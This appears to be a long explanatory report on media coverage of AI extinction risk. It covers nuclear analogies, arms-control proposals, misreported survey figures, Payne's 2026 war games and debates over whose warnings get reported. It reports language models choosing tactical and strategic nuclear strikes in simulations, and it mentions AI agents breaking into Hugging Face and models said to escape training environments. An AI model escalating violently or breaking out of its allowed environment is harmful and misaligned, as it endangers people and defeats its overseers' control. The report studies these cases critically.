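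Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told *Fortune* that a longer text might have buried the main message and that "people might object to small details". That explains why the statement was short, but not why it used "extinction" instead of a broader word such as "catastrophe". The word made the statement more frightening but also narrower, because an AI-assisted attack that killed a million people would not be an extinction. The signatories also did not specify how extinction might happen, so people who feared rogue machines and people who feared engineered viruses could both sign it.

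Read literally, the statement is a request to give the risk of extinction from AI the kind of attention that nuclear war gets. The signatories did not claim that AI works like a bomb, or that extinction from AI is as likely as a nuclear war. Readers can easily miss this because the statement lists AI next to nuclear war, which encourages them to compare how dangerous the two are.

Some of the first reports were sceptical. Meyer wrote in *Fortune* that the statement could feed a "moral panic" and that it ignored harms AI was already causing, such as propaganda and bias. In the *Bulletin*, Goudarzi called the fear of AI systems with human-like abilities "science fictionish" and asked why people who found the technology so alarming kept releasing it. Her doubts are surprising there because scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, founded the *Bulletin* in 1945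 to warn the public about nuclear weapons. Both journalists printed the statement in full, so readers could judge the wording for themselves.

### Nuclear comparisons in three newspapers

According to the University of Manchester, Magalhães and Smit found that comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons or climate change were common in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo*. Their sample covers June 2020 to September 2023, which includes the weeks after the extinction statement. A newspaper that quoted the statement was repeating someone else's nuclear comparison.

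The researchers describe the coverage as a discourse of "open-ended technological inevitability", in which AI will certainly transform society but nobody knows how. They also call it a "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over the technology, and journalists both report on the struggle and take part in it. Magalhães criticises journalists for presenting AI as inevitable, which he argues served the interests of big technology companies. He thinks newspapers should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance.

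Readers who take the nuclear comparison seriously have some reason to think that people can slow or stop AI, which conflicts with the idea that it is inevitable. Most countries never built nuclear weapons, and those with the largest arsenals negotiated limits on them. Nobody seems to have counted how many articles drew that lesson and how many used the comparison only to convey fear. The large content analyses of AI news count harms, tones or frames, and none of those described so far has a category for nuclear comparisons. Magalhães and Smit show that the comparison recurs in three countries, but it remains unclear how common it is or whether it spread after May 2023.

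### The size of the harm

Both a nuclear war and the worst imagined failures of AI could kill a large part of humanity, but people understand the harm from nuclear weapons better. Atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, and physicists can calculate what a warhead of a given size would do to a city. Nobody can make that kind of calculation for AI, because researchers propose several routes to extinction and none of them has happened. A warhead also has one function, whereas the same AI model may draft an email, help design a drug or break into a server.

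*Today's AI Threat*, an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that AI risk is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight, cool the climate and ruin harvests far from any explosion. In the analogy, AI would cause harm by disrupting connected systems in ways that are hard to foresee. The essay's examples are disinformation that creates distrust, algorithms that increase polarisation and synthetic media that weaken democracy. It also warns that treating AI like a sudden nuclear attack could revive the "all-or-nothing thinking" of the arms race.

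The comparison with nuclear winter suits harms that build up gradually, which the image of a mushroom cloud obscures. But nuclear winter would follow a nuclear war, and the famine could kill more people than the bombs. Polarisation and fake videos are far less severe than a worldwide crop failure, so the essay's comparison exaggerates the harms it is meant to highlight. It is also little help in understanding an abrupt loss of control, which is what some researchers fear most.

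### An arms race

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, summarise the Cold War and suggest that replacing "nuclear weapons" with "AI" would describe a similarly turbulent history. In their account, the United States first tried to lock in its lead. As the Soviet Union caught up, the two countries arrived at mutually assured destruction, the idea that neither could win a nuclear war and so neither should start one. Both kept looking for an advantage through bigger bombs, more warheads on each missile and better defences. This made the balance unstable, and the two countries began to negotiate limits.

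AI resembles this history because each competitor fears what will happen if another gets ahead. Fujimoto and Benz also list three differences that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison pointed out in 2023. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead AI development and may undervalue national interests. Nuclear weapons are physical objects that need a huge infrastructure, while AI is digital. AI also advances so fast that the technology may have changed by the time negotiators reach an agreement.

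AI also differs from nuclear weapons in having civilian uses. A country with a thousand warheads gains little from another thousand, but a better AI model can earn money and speed up research. AI companies therefore have a reason to keep developing better models even if none of them fears its rivals.

Some strategists have also borrowed the idea of deterrence from the Cold War. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI. The name echoes mutually assured destruction, but the threat is to sabotage a rival's project before it is finished rather than to retaliate after an attack. States would have to detect the project in time and agree on what counts as a bid for dominance.

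### Oppenheimer

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and later opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Stories that compare an AI researcher to him are about conscience. Hinton suits the comparison well because he left Google and then warned the public about a technology he had helped to create.

The timing is different, though. The Manhattan Project's scientists worked in secret for a government at war, and the public learned about the bomb only after Hiroshima. AI researchers are warning about a catastrophe that has not happened, and many of them are still building the technology, so "regret" doesn't describe their position well.

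People can also invoke the same history to boast. *Researchers predict artificial intelligence could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'* (Koberg, 2023) repeats a *New York Times* account of a 2019 interview in which Altman compared OpenAI with the Manhattan Project, citing "the level of ambition we aspire to". Altman was talking about the size of the undertaking, but in an article about catastrophe the comparison looks like an admission of danger.

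### A model for international control

Fujimoto and Benz defend the nuclear comparison as a guide to controlling military AI, though they grant that no historical parallel fits perfectly. They argue that nuclear arms control dealt with dangers of comparable size, that it provides the longest record of hostile superpowers building checks they could both trust, and that AI researchers already know its basic ideas. The second reason is the strongest, because sceptics dispute that the dangers are comparable, and familiarity makes a comparison easy to explain but does not show that it is correct.

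Verification is the hardest part of nuclear arms control to copy. Under the INF treaty, which banned a class of missiles, inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. They used a device that measured neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz write that AI has no equivalent, because researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

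Training the most powerful AI models takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, and inspectors could count those chips. But a finished model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it, which nobody can do with a warhead.

Fujimoto and Benz conclude that arms control is not ready for AI and want AI researchers to help develop it. They suggest that it may be too early for formal limits and point to confidence-building measures, in which rivals share information without accepting limits. The nuclear model has also weakened. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

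### "Nuclear-level catastrophe"

Koberg's April 2023 Fox News article reported that 36% of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, thought AI decisions could cause a "nuclear-level catastrophe". The figure came from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey answered by 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field's main venues, about 5% of those eligible.

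Of the respondents who took a side, 36% agreed at least weakly that it was "plausible" that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". The other 64% disagreed. These percentages exclude people who called the question ill-posed, felt uninformed or preferred not to answer. Such people made up less than 20% of responses to every question, so about 29% to 36% of all respondents agreed.

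Koberg gave the 36% correctly and told readers that more researchers had disagreed than agreed. However, the article misquoted the survey by replacing "plausible" with "possible", a much weaker claim, since almost anything is possible. The headline was more misleading because it did not indicate how many researchers it meant, so readers could assume that most agreed. It also used "predict", which suggested a forecast, although someone who gives a disaster a 2% chance might call it plausible without predicting it.

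The phrase "nuclear-level catastrophe" came from Michael and colleagues' paper, not from a journalist. They used it as a short label for the survey question, and respondents never saw it. Koberg found the survey through Stanford's *AI Index Report*. The label left out the question's word "plausible", but it also understated the severity. A reactor accident might count as "nuclear-level", while respondents were judging something as bad as an all-out war. Some complained that the question's wording was far too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder version. The 36% therefore probably understates how many were seriously worried about AI.

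Koberg also did not mention that the survey took place in May and June 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Readers in April 2023 could easily have taken the result as the experts' reaction to ChatGPT. Michael and colleagues did not ask how AI might cause a catastrophe, so their result supports comparing AI with nuclear weapons only in the size of the possible catastrophe.

### The 95% of war games

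In February 2026, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) made the link between AI and nuclear weapons more literal. In its simulations, the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne distinguishes tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, from strategic ones, which would destroy cities.

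| Level reached | Games in which either side reached it | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic attack | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full strategic nuclear war | Three occurrences | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The 95% therefore means that at least one side crossed the tactical threshold in 20 of the 21 games. Gemini deliberately chose one of the three strategic attacks. The other two happened when a rule that simulated accidents raised GPT-5.2's choices to the highest level.

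Tom's Hardware had the most exact headline, *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*, which also included the three strategic strikes and the 20 matches out of 21. The 95% is a share of games, but Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) presented it as a share of the time. The models made about 650 choices, and Payne analysed the responses to 268 nuclear-level ones, a category that appears to include alerts and threats. Even with both sides' last moves in every game added, which had no response to analyse, the total is less than half of all choices.

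Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) described the models as liking the weapons and ended with the line "AI likes nukes (for now)." It also reported that all the models used tactical weapons in nearly all the simulations, which is not true of GPT-5.2. But it gave the number of games and quoted Payne's reassurance that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". Payne is concerned that militaries already use such models for advice.

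The OECD database that misdated the Hugging Face break-in also covers this study, in an entry titled *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026). The entry's AI-generated summary attributes the study to King's College London "and other institutions", but Payne, who works at King's, was the only author. "Nuclear war" is a defensible term for tactical strikes, but many readers will imagine a full-scale exchange, which a model chose only once.

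Some errors made the results sound milder. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reported tactical nuclear use in about 75% of games and strategic threats in about half. The writer may have averaged the three models' separate rates, which gives 76% and 43%. The article also reported that no model had voluntarily started an all-out war, although Gemini chose to start one.

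The university contributed to both the confusion and the drama, and journalists did not have to add much. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives 95% as the rate of nuclear signalling in its headline and as the rate of tactical nuclear use in a quotation from Payne. Both figures are in the paper, because both sides signalled in 95% of the games. The release's pictures show a person facing a ruined city and a burning globe above a robot's hand. In a summary for general readers, *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) suggested that one of Gemini's threats should give readers "goosebumps" and ended with a play on Oppenheimer's line about becoming Death.

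*AI Hype Goes Nucular*, a critical essay, traces the story's spread from *New Scientist* to Axios, Vox and NPR within ten days. It argues that tales of immoral chatbots flatter the technology by implying that it is intelligent enough to have bad intentions. That is a reasonable worry about a headline such as *Newsweek*'s "AI Chooses Nuclear Option in 95% of War Simulations". But Axios's article does contain information beyond its headline, contrary to the essay's claim that none of the articles do.

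### What the games could show

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive action in a turn generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and enough territory won the game. Threats to destroy cities gained much less until either side had crossed the tactical threshold. The models received the outcome of every turn but not the score attached to each option. One commenter on Slashdot, a technology forum, argued that an AI has nothing at risk in such a game, so "the only reward is to win".

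The scenarios also gave the models reasons to escalate. In one, the models read that a failure to strike first "means certain destruction". In another, defeat meant the end of the country's political system, and "all options must be considered". In others, the country would lose its allies or its standing if it backed down. This makes it less surprising that no model ever chose any of the eight concessions available.

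The 95% may also include some games in which no model decided to use a nuclear weapon. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games and raised a model's choice by one to three steps on the scale. One step was enough to turn a nuclear threat into a tactical strike. Payne's category of tactical use also covers everything above a certain point on the scale, including two kinds of threat. The paper's totals do not show whether either problem affected the count. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Even if they were a random sample of possible games, 20 out of 21 would be compatible with a true rate from about 77% to 99%.

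The rules cannot explain everything, because the models behaved differently under them. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. When it played itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Payne suspects that training had made the model cautious, but that time pressure could overcome this caution. He admits that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario.

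Payne did not have people play the same game, so his results cannot show that human leaders would have been more restrained under these rules. He cites an earlier study of a simulated crisis between the United States and China, in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts. Fujimoto and Benz summarise another earlier study, in which five older models all tended to escalate, but peaceful actions were more common and nuclear strikes were rare. The rate of nuclear use evidently depends heavily on the models and the game.

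In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) consider Payne's paper more careful than most of the headlines about it. They suspect that the AI models learned to escalate from their training texts. Published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter enemies, and few authors write about how to accept defeat. Panda and Reddie also stress that games between AI models are evidence about the models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

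League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect instead that the design of Payne's game led to the escalation. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them set their own aims. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when League and Dawson instructed that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers ran each version just a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they cannot tell which difference from Payne's design mattered. To find out, they propose running a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, varying only the players' goals and the format of their moves.

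## Whose warnings about AI get reported, and why does it matter?

News about AI relies heavily on sources who work for technology companies, and the best-known warnings have come from a small number of famous entrepreneurs, scientists and executives. Readers often judge these warnings by who makes them. Some critics say that executives who warn of catastrophe are advertising their products or seeking rules that suit them. That may explain some warnings, but others come from people who don't sell AI, and a warning can be true even if the person making it has something to gain.

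### Why journalists return to the same people

In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) asked British technology journalists how they find sources. Finding a new source takes time, and the person may not say anything usable. One journalist said that broadcasters in particular find somebody with "a plausible manner" and then "stick to them for maybe too long". Traffic targets also push some reporters at tabloids and online outlets towards subjects that have drawn readers before.

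Some of the journalists admitted reusing quotations from press releases or other outlets' articles. This repeats a warning without adding evidence. If ten websites quote the same sentence from one interview, readers may conclude that concern is widespread, even though they have read only one person's opinion.

Prominent people also seem well informed. The head of an AI company has probably seen systems that the public has not. A warning from such a person is a news event in itself. An open letter has a publication date, a list of names and a demand that fits in a headline, while a risk of extinction has no date and no pictures. In *'Journalists are feeding the AI hype machine'*, Emily Bell, who directs the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, says that executives such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk now offer opinions so often that they help keep the news cycle going.

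### How often industry speaks

In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) studied eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, nearly twice as many as universities and six times as many as government. Most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers.

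Musk alone appeared in 12% of the articles, but that figure covers any reference to him, so it doesn't show how often the outlets reported his warnings. The Oxford Internet Institute's 2018 press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources*, gives the 33% as a share of articles, but the 2019 follow-up gives it as a share of unique sources. These measures differ because one article can cite several people.

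For the follow-up, Brennen and colleagues listed the 150 most cited academic AI experts in each of two countries and counted how often 114 British and American news outlets mentioned them between 1980 and 2019.

| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Scholars with ties to industry | 13% | 19% |
| Their share of academic citations | 15.0% | 19.3% |
| Their share of news mentions | 56.6% | 71.9% |
| Share of news mentions that went to the ten most mentioned scholars | 76.9% | 70.0% |
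| Women's share of news mentions | 1.4% | 11.4% |

More than half of these eminent scholars had no news mentions, and the researchers found no relationship between how often other academics cited a scholar and how often journalists mentioned them. A reader who sees the title "professor" may be hearing from someone who also works for a technology company. But the ties to industry may not have caused the attention, because although companies have large publicity departments, they also recruit academics who are already well known.

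In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) examined a sample of *New York Times* articles about AI from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Some of this is unavoidable, because a reporter covering a company's lawsuit or new product has to talk to the company. Barakat also noticed that the newspaper called industry employees "AI experts" but a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", and argues that this lowers the professor's standing. Readers could equally have taken "outside" to mean that the professor was independent.

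According to an online summary of *AI hype in journalism*, the editorial of a special issue of *Digital Journalism*, reporters covering automation used to rely on government officials and administrators, then turned to technology executives once "AI" became the dominant frame. The finding appears to come from Shorey and Rodriguez's *Automating Essential Work* (2025), a study of 82 American newspaper and magazine articles about one industry, recycling sorting, from March 2014 to February 2024.

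Before AI waste-sorting robots arrived in 2017, none of the articles in the study quoted a company that made sorting machines. Afterwards, articles began to quote the makers' executives, though local officials and plant managers remained the main people promoting automation. Earlier articles described how plastic bags could jam the machines, while articles about AI stressed its accuracy and said less about its failures. One manufacturer's founder said his robots sorted waste more accurately than people. The study covers only one trade, so it can't show that the same thing happened in reporting on medicine or warfare.

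None of these studies counted warnings by who issued them. An executive who praises a product and one who predicts disaster both count as industry sources, so finding out whose warnings became news requires looking at the warnings themselves.

### From celebrities to employees

The most famous people to warn about AI in the 2010s came from outside AI research: the physicist Stephen Hawking, the software entrepreneur Bill Gates, and Elon Musk, who made cars and rockets. In May 2023, Associated Press' *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's dangers* (2023) called sounding the alarm "a popular pastime" and named Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the 99-year-old Henry Kissinger. But it reported that warnings from inside the field were drawing particular attention.

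In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, along with hundreds of researchers whom FLI had approached before publication. News coverage concentrated on a few famous names and treated the other signatories simply as supporters.

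For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked the letter's other signatories why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, nearly all of them early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of those. Almost none had expected a pause to happen, and most did not share the letter's apocalyptic scenario. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole letter.

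They signed because they wanted to slow the race between companies, give cautious developers an excuse to wait, push regulators to act or get the public's attention. Many worried about misinformation, lost jobs, people's attachment to chatbots or the concentration of power. A minority feared extinction. James Koppel argued that even a 1% chance of AI eradicating humanity would be enough reason not to build it.

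Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a university course and admit that their sample was very small and biased. Their questionnaire didn't ask about extinction, so they based "most" on their own reading of interviews and written comments. Signatories with reservations may also have been more eager than others to explain themselves. Still, the replies show that it is wrong to report the number of signatures on such a letter as the number of experts who fear extinction.

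In early May 2023, news coverage of AI risk focused on one scientist, Geoffrey Hinton. He told the *New York Times* that he had left Google, where he had worked since it bought his company at auction for US$44 million, according to Startup Daily's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton pulls the pin with Google* (2023). Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023) reproduced a tweet in which Hinton objected to the newspaper's account. He wrote that the article implied he had left in order to criticise Google, when he had left so that he could discuss AI's dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had "acted very responsibly". Electronic Specifier's *Dr Geoffrey Hinton warns of AI dangers as he quits Google* also reported that his age, 75, was a factor in his decision.

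A scientist who resigns in protest makes a better story than one who retires and then speaks freely. Startup Daily wrote that Hinton's departure from Google raised the question of whether technology giants had silenced the people best qualified to inform the public, although Hinton had made no such accusation against Google. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported his denial but quoted him as saying that AI posed "profound risks to society and humanity". That phrase is from the pause letter, so DW probably confused the letter with Hinton's own remarks. Hinton's fears included convincing fakes, lost jobs and machines more intelligent than people. He had once thought such machines were at least 30 to 50 years away. Later that month he signed the 22-word statement on extinction.

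In October 2025, celebrities returned to the headlines. FLI published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human minds, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The organiser's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, put the AI pioneers Hinton and Yoshua Bengio first in its list of signatories. The press had other priorities:

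- Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI labs*, named three famous people in the headline before reaching the scientists.
- Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* did not mention the scientists in its headline at all.
- Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) illustrated the story with Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Bannon, Donald Trump's former aide.

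Prince Harry's signature has some relevance to the second condition, public support, but none to whether superintelligence would be dangerous. The statement was partly a claim that people of very different politics want a say. More than 50,000 people eventually signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

The next big warning came from people who were still building the technology. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. A copy of the signatory list made that day by a GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's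 AI division. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, noted a day later that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter, so signing it was little sign of defiance at those two companies.

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that the letter asked the American government only to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, in case AI systems began designing their successors faster than people could understand or control them. The title of an AI Daily Brief newsletter, *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), was wrong on two points, since the signatories had not yet asked for a slowdown and were employees rather than the whole industry.

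As in 2023, the signatories disagreed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported comments that some of them had left on the letter's website. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

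The signatories' jobs gave the letter much of its political force. When Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it a week later, he cited "serious warnings from the people building them". In his statement, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026), he also repeated the escape story, claiming that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had "escaped their secure training environments", although Anthropic's tests had not been closed off.

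### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Michael Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, makes the case for suspicion in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). His argument has four steps:

1. AI companies need investors and customers to commit huge sums before the business has proved itself. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar share offerings.
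2. People will commit that money only if they believe AI is extraordinarily powerful.
3. A technology that could wipe out humanity must be extraordinarily powerful.
4. Talk of extinction therefore helps to sell AI, whether or not the speaker intends it to.

Serazio quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and replies that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising. He doesn't say that the warnings are insincere or false.

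The step from 3 to 4 is the weak one. Customers want power they can direct, and a firm that has just read about AI agents breaking into another company has a reason to put off buying its own. Serazio's own research supports this. In more than 70 television commercials for AI, he found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, with products that organise book clubs and write children's fan letters. Companies apparently don't use the threat of extinction in their paid advertising. Investors may respond differently, since they are betting on what AI will do later.

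A reputation for dangerous abilities can also cost a company money. Nolan reported that the American government suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in the summer of 2026, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable.

In another version of the argument, leading companies might warn of catastrophe to get safety rules that keep competitors out, because established companies can afford to comply and newcomers often cannot. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, described this criticism in a discussion published by AIhub (2023). In the same discussion, Sanmay Das of George Mason University suspected that talk of existential risk could help to keep regulation away. If the theory can explain both seeking and avoiding regulation, then nothing a company does will count against it. To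 be testable, it has to specify which rule would benefit which company.

Some warnings do come from people who could gain from the restrictions they propose. Musk signed the pause letter the same month he registered his own AI company, xAI, which had the most to gain if the leading companies stopped. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on the chips and copying techniques that help China build powerful open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. Testing would burden Anthropic too, but the other controls would mainly hurt its competitors.

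The argument that talk of doom attracts investors is harder to apply to companies that want less control. Three days before Amodei's proposal, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter supporting open models. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that his rivals' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the same day that his chief scientist signed the employees' letter. Zuckerberg also sells AI and needs investors, so he would have little reason to object to such talk if it reliably attracted them.

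Some warnings also come from people who don't sell AI. Dietterich, who considered the extinction debate a distraction, said Hinton and Bengio were among those who were "genuinely concerned", though he feared that others were exploiting them. He was harsher about the nonprofits behind the 2023 letters, saying that they depended on donors who worry about existential threats and that their statements resembled politicians' fundraising letters. Their need for donations gives these nonprofits a financial interest in the issue, but no reason to make AI look like a good investment.

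Other people have risked money or their careers to give a warning. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former employees keep such shares. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reported that a group of former employees also accused AI companies that year of retaliating against people who raised safety concerns. Willingness to make a sacrifice is good evidence that someone is sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

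The staff who signed in July 2026 are harder to classify. Many probably own shares that would lose value in a slowdown, but they gave up nothing by signing. One complaint that The AI Daily Brief collected was that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual answer in its title. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does worse by holding back alone, even though all would do better if they held back together. This answer is coherent, but it also suits companies that want to continue the work.

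### What a motive can show

A person with something to gain may still be telling the truth, but the motive changes how much their word counts as evidence. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates by how much.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain danger is real. An executive would warn about it 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it were not, because warning is good for business either way. A scientist with no stake would warn 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the executive's warning should raise the reader's estimate to

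0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

and the scientist's warning should raise it to 40%. The motive makes the executive's warning worth much less, but it doesn't turn the warning into evidence that the danger is imaginary. The same discount applies to reassurance. Huang sells the chips that AI runs on, so his optimism deserves as much suspicion as Amodei's alarm.

Evidence that outsiders can check doesn't depend on anyone's motives. METR's investigators read the messages of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and their findings would be just as true if OpenAI had hoped to profit from the story.

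Journalists should report any interest behind a warning along with the warning itself, and ask what evidence there is besides the speaker's word. Transformer, for example, disclosed that FLI, which organised the superintelligence statement, gives money to Transformer's publisher. By contrast, four of the five British articles that Horváthová read closely included no questions about motives. Reporters can also separate a warning from the policy that comes with it. Whether AI is dangerous does not depend on who would profit from people believing it is, although who would profit from a licensing rule is relevant to whether the rule is a good one.

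Interviewing someone outside the companies helps only if that person might disagree. In an article about the July 2026 letter, Nolan quoted the founder of an AI watchdog group, the head of policy at the AI Policy Network and a researcher who had founded the nonprofit Evitable. None worked for the companies, but all three treated the danger as serious, and the article quoted nobody who thought it was exaggerated.

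### Who is missing

The clearest gap that researchers have measured is the absence of workers. Shorey and Rodriguez found no quotations from sorters in the 82 articles about recycling. The closest was a quotation from a robotics company's vice president, who said that custodians were "fans" of his firm's smart bin. Sorters know how often the machines jam and what they miss, so leaving them out removes the people most likely to contradict a sales claim. Artists were better represented. A 2023 *New York Times* article included objections from artists that companies had trained AI on their work without permission.

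In the *New York Times* articles that Barakat studied, 61% of the people mentioned came from the technology industry and only 3.5% from campaign groups and other parts of civil society. Reporters tended to cast people from outside the industry as sceptics, whatever they had said. Nielsen notes that researchers found "very few critical voices" in Canada's established news media. Women were 6% of the 300 scholars in the 2019 study and received 6.7% of the mentions, so in that sample journalists mostly reproduced an existing imbalance among highly cited researchers.

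The source studies don't show how often the news leaves out critics who reject both the extinction warnings and the industry's optimism, because none counts these critics separately. They did get some coverage in 2023. Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol told AIhub that the BBC and the *Guardian* had run quite a few articles urging people to concentrate on nearer dangers. The studies also give no figure for social scientists, who study how institutions and workplaces respond to new technology. In the 2019 study, two of the 12 scholars whom British and American journalists mentioned most were philosophers, but it sampled only people who listed AI or machine learning as their speciality, so it would have missed most sociologists and economists.

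## How do warnings about AI spread on social media and from there into the news?

People who post about AI's harms mostly describe things that have happened to them, such as wrong answers, lost accounts and leaked data. Nobody seems to have a good count of posts about extinction, but a few of them reach very large audiences, sometimes helped by a more frightening title or a sponsor's money. The most successful was Jacob Coxon's announcement in September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic, which had more than 100 million views within two days. Within a week, the danger of AI was the top story on American evening television. Coxon reached far more people than others who had given similar warnings, and the main explanations for this are unrelated to whether he was right.

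### What Reddit users complain about

The largest study of posts about AI's harms covers Reddit, a site with many thousands of discussion forums. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected 5.7 million posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. The posts came from the 1,000 forums where complaints about AI were most common, so they don't represent Reddit as a whole. Google's language model Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite flagged about 575,000 of them as describing a harm from AI. It then drew up categories based on the posts, not on an expert's list, and sorted the posts into them. A post could fall into several categories.

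| Category | Posts | Share of posts about harms |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration with products, such as usage limits and slow responses | 259,820 | 45% |
| False statements, faulty code and other errors | 94,005 | 16% |
| Privacy, including surveillance | 73,815 | 13% |
| Misleading content, including deepfakes and propaganda | 45,170 | 7.9% |
| Anxiety and existential distress | 40,959 | 7.1% |
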